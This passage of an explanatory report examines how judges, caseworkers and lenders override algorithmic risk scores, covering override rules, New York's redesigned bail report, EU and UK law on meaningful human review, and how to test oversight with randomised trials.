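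Requiring staff to give reasons makes each override take some effort, though perhaps very little. In Kentucky, a judge could meet this requirement with the words "flight risk". US federal probation officers needed both a reason and a supervisor's approval for a discretionary override, yet supervisors approved many that counted facts twice, and accuracy still fell. A supervisor who knows only what the officer has written can't add new information, and may share the officer's fear of blame. In Allegheny County, call workers set aside about a third of "mandatory" investigations despite a similar approval rule. These results don't show that the rules are useless, because staff might have made more and worse overrides without them.

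The effect of making overrides take more effort depends on which overrides people give up. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a judge overrides the score 150 times, 90 of them correctly, and makes 160 errors in total. Suppose a new form leads her to drop 50 of those overrides.

| Overrides she drops | Correct ones among the 50 dropped | Correct ones among the 100 left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
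| Mostly weak ones | 15 | 75 | 140 |
| A random selection | 30 | 60 | 170 |
| Mostly good ones that are hard to explain | 40 | 50 | 190 |

Adherence rises from 85% to 90% in every row, but the form reduces errors only if more than half of the dropped overrides were wrong.

A form that staff complete only when they disagree also makes agreement the easier choice, especially on a busy day. It leaves no record of why they agreed, so a manager can't tell whether they considered the case carefully or just accepted the score. Requiring approval only for lenient overrides would push staff towards harsher decisions in the same way.

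This imbalance can exist even without a form. The behavioural-design organisation ideas42 interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defence lawyers. Its report, *Redesigning NYC’s Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), suggests that judges may feel they need reasons to depart from the prosecutor's recommendation but not to follow it. The prosecutor also speaks in person, while the tool's advice is on a sheet of paper. An organisation could even out the effort by asking for a one-line reason for every decision, or for a full explanation in a random sample of decisions.

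Asking staff to record their reasons for overrides produces useful data even when it does not restrain them. For example, officers' written comments at the Chinese lender helped researchers find out which overrides worked.

### Limits and lists

A limit on override rates might have helped the firms in Hoffman and colleagues' study, where managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. It would have suited the mid-Atlantic bail court poorly, because the more and less accurate judges there overrode the tool about equally often, so a limit would have restricted both groups alike.

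An overall limit can also change the balance between harsher and more lenient overrides. Suppose that in one month a tool recommends release for 900 defendants and detention for 100. A judge detains 100 of the first group and releases 50 of the second, so she makes 150 overrides and sends 150 people to jail. The court then limits her to 100 overrides a month. If she fears blame for releasing people, she will give up the 50 lenient overrides. That cuts her overrides by a third but raises the number of people in jail by a third, to 200. Separate limits for harsher and more lenient overrides would prevent this, although a judge who used up either allowance could still be unable to make a justified override late in the month.

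A court could instead allow overrides only for facts on a list. This could reduce noise, which seems to have caused most of the extra errors made by less accurate bail judges. The list could also exclude facts that the tool has already counted. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts outside the tool, such as how much money bail a defendant can afford.

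But a list of permitted reasons can turn a common fear into policy, as the federal probation list did for people convicted of sex offences. Their adjusted risk levels then had almost no predictive value. A list will also miss facts that nobody foresaw. An "other" category that requires a written explanation allows for them. If staff use it often, that would suggest the list needs revising.

### Feedback and earned discretion

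ideas42 points out that judges become more comfortable with arraignment decisions as they gain experience, even if they never learn how accurate those decisions are. It recommends a dashboard that gives judges outcome data, both for their own cases and for the court as a whole.

Badly designed feedback could make judges harsher without making them more accurate, because judges can learn from their past cases which releases were mistaken but not which detentions were needless. A better dashboard would also count the released people who returned to court, and include outcomes from colleagues who released more people with the same scores. Feedback tied to incentives can have mixed effects, as it did when the Chinese lender began evaluating officers explicitly on defaults.

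Giving more discretion to decision-makers with a good record seems sensible, given how much the bail judges differed, but that record is hard to measure. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge, of which about 500 ended in release. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives each judge's rate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the 2.4 points by which overrides raised misconduct on average. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take more than 5,000 releases per judge.

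Experience did not reliably predict skill among either the bail judges or the radiologists, so seniority cannot replace a measured record of performance. An organisation will probably learn faster by pooling cases across staff and testing how well each kind of override works, such as those based on a new address or a family member's offer of help.

An organisation can also allow more discretion in some cases than in others. In Dane County, however, researchers estimated that the best rule they could find for when to show the advice would bring only a small gain.

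### The redesigned report in New York

ideas42 and its partners tried to improve the advice itself. Between 2017 and 2019 they redesigned the release assessment that New York City's Criminal Justice Agency gives to judges. Two partners analysed more than 1.6 million cases to build a new formula, while ideas42 worked on the page that judges read.

Judges had told ideas42 that they had little time, did not know how the agency calculated the points and could not tell what a score meant. When they looked at the old report, they concentrated on the information about the defendant and paid little attention to the recommendation, which did not stand out. The new report had to fit on black-and-white paper, and ideas42 made these changes:

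- It put the recommendation at the bottom of the page in a larger space, because many judges flipped through their papers from the bottom right corner.
- It described the chance of returning to court instead of the chance of missing it, since most defendants return.
- It gave that chance as a frequency, such as "87 out of 100". In research that ideas42 cites, 10% of doctors correctly worked out a patient's chance of cancer from percentages, but nearly 50% did so from frequencies.
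- It printed the whole range of scores, so that a judge could compare the defendant with others.
- It listed the points for each factor and separated the facts in the formula from other facts, which judges wanted to keep for other purposes.

Most of these changes make the score easier to understand. ideas42 also suggested ways to make judges trust it more. One was to make the recommendation "seem as reliable as possible", for example by mentioning the millions of cases behind it. Another was to give a range of risk and let judges decide within it, because people are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust. More trust would help when the recommendation is right, but it would also make judges more likely to follow a wrong one.

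ideas42 reports no controlled test of the redesign. The layout was also only one of several changes. The old tool recommended release on recognizance for 34.8% of people and the new one for 88.4%, and New York's bail law changed in January 2020. The new formula nearly removed the racial gap in recommendations, which had been 9.4 percentage points between white and Black defendants. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the new page made judges more likely to follow a given recommendation.

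Goh and colleagues found that adherence fell in violent felony cases, and this decline happened entirely while the new design was in use. Adherence might have fallen further with the old page, but clear presentation did not stop the decline. An organisation could test a new layout by randomly assigning the old report to half of its cases and the new one to the other half, without changing the formula.

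### What the law requires

An organisation can't choose its override rule on accuracy alone, because the law may require a person to have real power over the decision. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

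These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date moves back a year to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The regulation also softened a separate duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

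Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

Calling a score advisory does not necessarily avoid this rule. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court did not say how often a lender must follow the score to meet that test. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

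The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act broadly allows such decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

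The Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have intervened but never looked at the case, the decision would not count as entirely automated, though it would under the test that applies to an employer or a bank.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the stricter test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. Every decision should be reviewed this way, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

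The ICO found that employers often failed this test when they used automated hiring tools. In a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person makes the final click. Some candidates in a hiring round may therefore get a human decision while others do not.

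An organisation could also fail the test by making overrides too difficult. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) notes that, according to the ICO, reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for an override. A strict limit on override rates, or a requirement for approval that supervisors almost never give, could weaken that confidence. Frequent agreement is less of a problem in itself, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool. The ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the case.

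The guidance may still change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Can people do what these laws ask?

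In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, most people can't reliably oversee an algorithm, because they often accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. Second, human review can make a faulty tool seem acceptable. The agency and the company that built the tool can then avoid responsibility, while the worker who was supposed to catch the errors takes the blame.

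Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review both the justification and the evidence before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

The evidence on Green's first claim is mixed. The findings on bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city and on managers who rejected candidates rated red at a glance support it. But Allegheny's call workers investigated more often when a technical fault made a family's score too low, and Dane County's commissioner made fewer needless demands for cash bail than the tool's recommendations alone would have produced. People can evidently oversee some tools in some settings, which weakens the claim that oversight fails in general but strengthens the case for making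 each agency test its own staff.

Human oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. A defendant may have a right to be heard by someone who can be persuaded and who is accountable for the decision. This is a good reason to keep a judge in a bail hearing, even if a tool ranks defendants by risk more accurately. It does not justify using a reviewer who has only a minute for each file, because she has no time to listen and little control over the outcome she would be blamed for.

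Governments are still adopting such rules. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, and questions whether it preserves accountability.

### Keeping a usable record

An organisation can use its own cases to collect the evidence Green asks for. For each case, it should log the score, the recommendation, the decision, the reason for the decision and who made it, before anyone knows the outcome. People who write their reasons later may fit them to what happened.

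The log should also include the versions of the tool and its rulebook, because rulebooks change, as New Jersey's did for gun charges. If other staff can adjust a recommendation before it reaches the final decision-maker, as in Tuolumne County, the log should include both the original and the adjusted recommendation.

Staff could also enter a provisional decision before they see the score. The organisation would then learn which recommendations changed their minds, and whether those changes were improvements. But people may stick to a decision they have already written down, so this step could change how they use the tool.

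### When does a harsher override pay?

An organisation must decide how bad each kind of error is before anyone can call an override a mistake. People who decide cases every day may not have done this. When ideas42 asked how likely a defendant should be to return to court for a judge to grant release, one judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way."

Suppose a missed harm costs c times as much as a needless intervention. If the risk of harm is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c. Intervening has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that it is needless. Intervening is therefore better when

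p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c).

The risk must exceed 50% to justify intervening if the two errors are equally bad (c = 1), but only 20% if a missed harm is four times as bad as an unnecessary intervention (c = 4). In the second case, a worker who puts the risk at 15% should accept a recommendation not to intervene, even if the case worries her.

The formula assumes that intervention always prevents the harm. A less effective intervention needs a higher risk to justify it. If it works only half the time, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + c/2), which is 33% when c is 4.

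By the same calculation, an override at risk p makes sense only if c is greater than (1 − p) / p. In New York, 4% of released people with the top score missed a hearing. Setting bail for someone at that risk would make sense only if one missed hearing were more than 24 times as bad as one needless demand for bail.

The judge may have good reason to think a defendant is riskier than the score implies. Suppose the score implies a 10% risk and c is 4. The odds of harm are then 1 to 9, and they must rise above 1 to 4 to justify a harsher override. Among people with the same score, the fact behind the override must therefore be more than 2.25 times as common in those who go on to cause harm as in those who don't. If c is 1, it must be more than 9 times as common. An organisation could use this test to decide which facts belong on a list of permitted reasons.

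### Comparing decision-makers fairly

The organisation should compare its decision-makers at equal release rates, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail decisions. It needs to assign cases by rota or at random, and to have some lenient staff whose cases show what happens when people whom stricter staff would detain are released.

Employers and lenders can apply the same idea to the share of people they hire or approve. A lender can also observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applications that its officers want to refuse against the tool's advice, and accepting the losses on the loans that fail. A court or a child-protection agency has much less freedom to experiment this way, because failures would harm victims and children.

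### Randomising the score

An organisation can test whether the tool helps decision-makers by showing them the score in a random half of cases, if the law allows it. Comparing decision-makers with one another does not show this. Kentucky's courts could not have withheld the score after June 2011, when judges were first required to hear the risk level. An agency under a similar requirement could still test a new layout, or introduce a new tool one office at a time, in random order.

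The main outcome should be one that the organisation can observe for everyone, whatever the decision, such as a hospital visit within a year. Suppose this event follows 25% of cases without the score, and the organisation hopes the score will lower that to 22%. The number of cases it needs in each arm (with and without the score) is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

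where p₁ is 0.25 and p₂ is 0.22. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is about 3,100 cases in each arm. Smaller effects require far more.

| Fall in the adverse event | Cases needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 25% to 20% | 1,100 |
| 25% to 22% | 3,100 |
| 25% to 23% | 7,200 |
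| 25% to 24% | 29,000 |

Even a fall of 3 percentage points may be too much to expect. If the score changes 6 decisions in every 100, half of those changes would have to prevent an adverse event to produce that fall. If the score prevented only 3 events in every 1,000 cases, as a rough calculation for Dane County suggested, a trial would need about 326,000 cases in each arm. Before starting a trial, an organisation should check how often the score changes decisions, which takes far fewer cases.

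The same method can test an override rule. For example, some teams might give a reason for every decision, while others give one only when they disagree with the tool. It is better to randomise whole teams than individual cases here, because people can't easily switch habits between cases. But decisions within a team resemble each other, so the trial needs more cases. If each team handles 100 cases and the correlation between outcomes within a team is 0.01, the required number roughly doubles, to about 6,200 in each arm.

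The organisation should also track how often staff intervene, since detaining more people would reduce missed hearings even if judges were no better at choosing whom to detain. It should run the trial for well over two months, because the early effects in Travis County had disappeared within two months. Few agencies have enough cases to do this alone, so several that use the same tool may need to run a joint trial.
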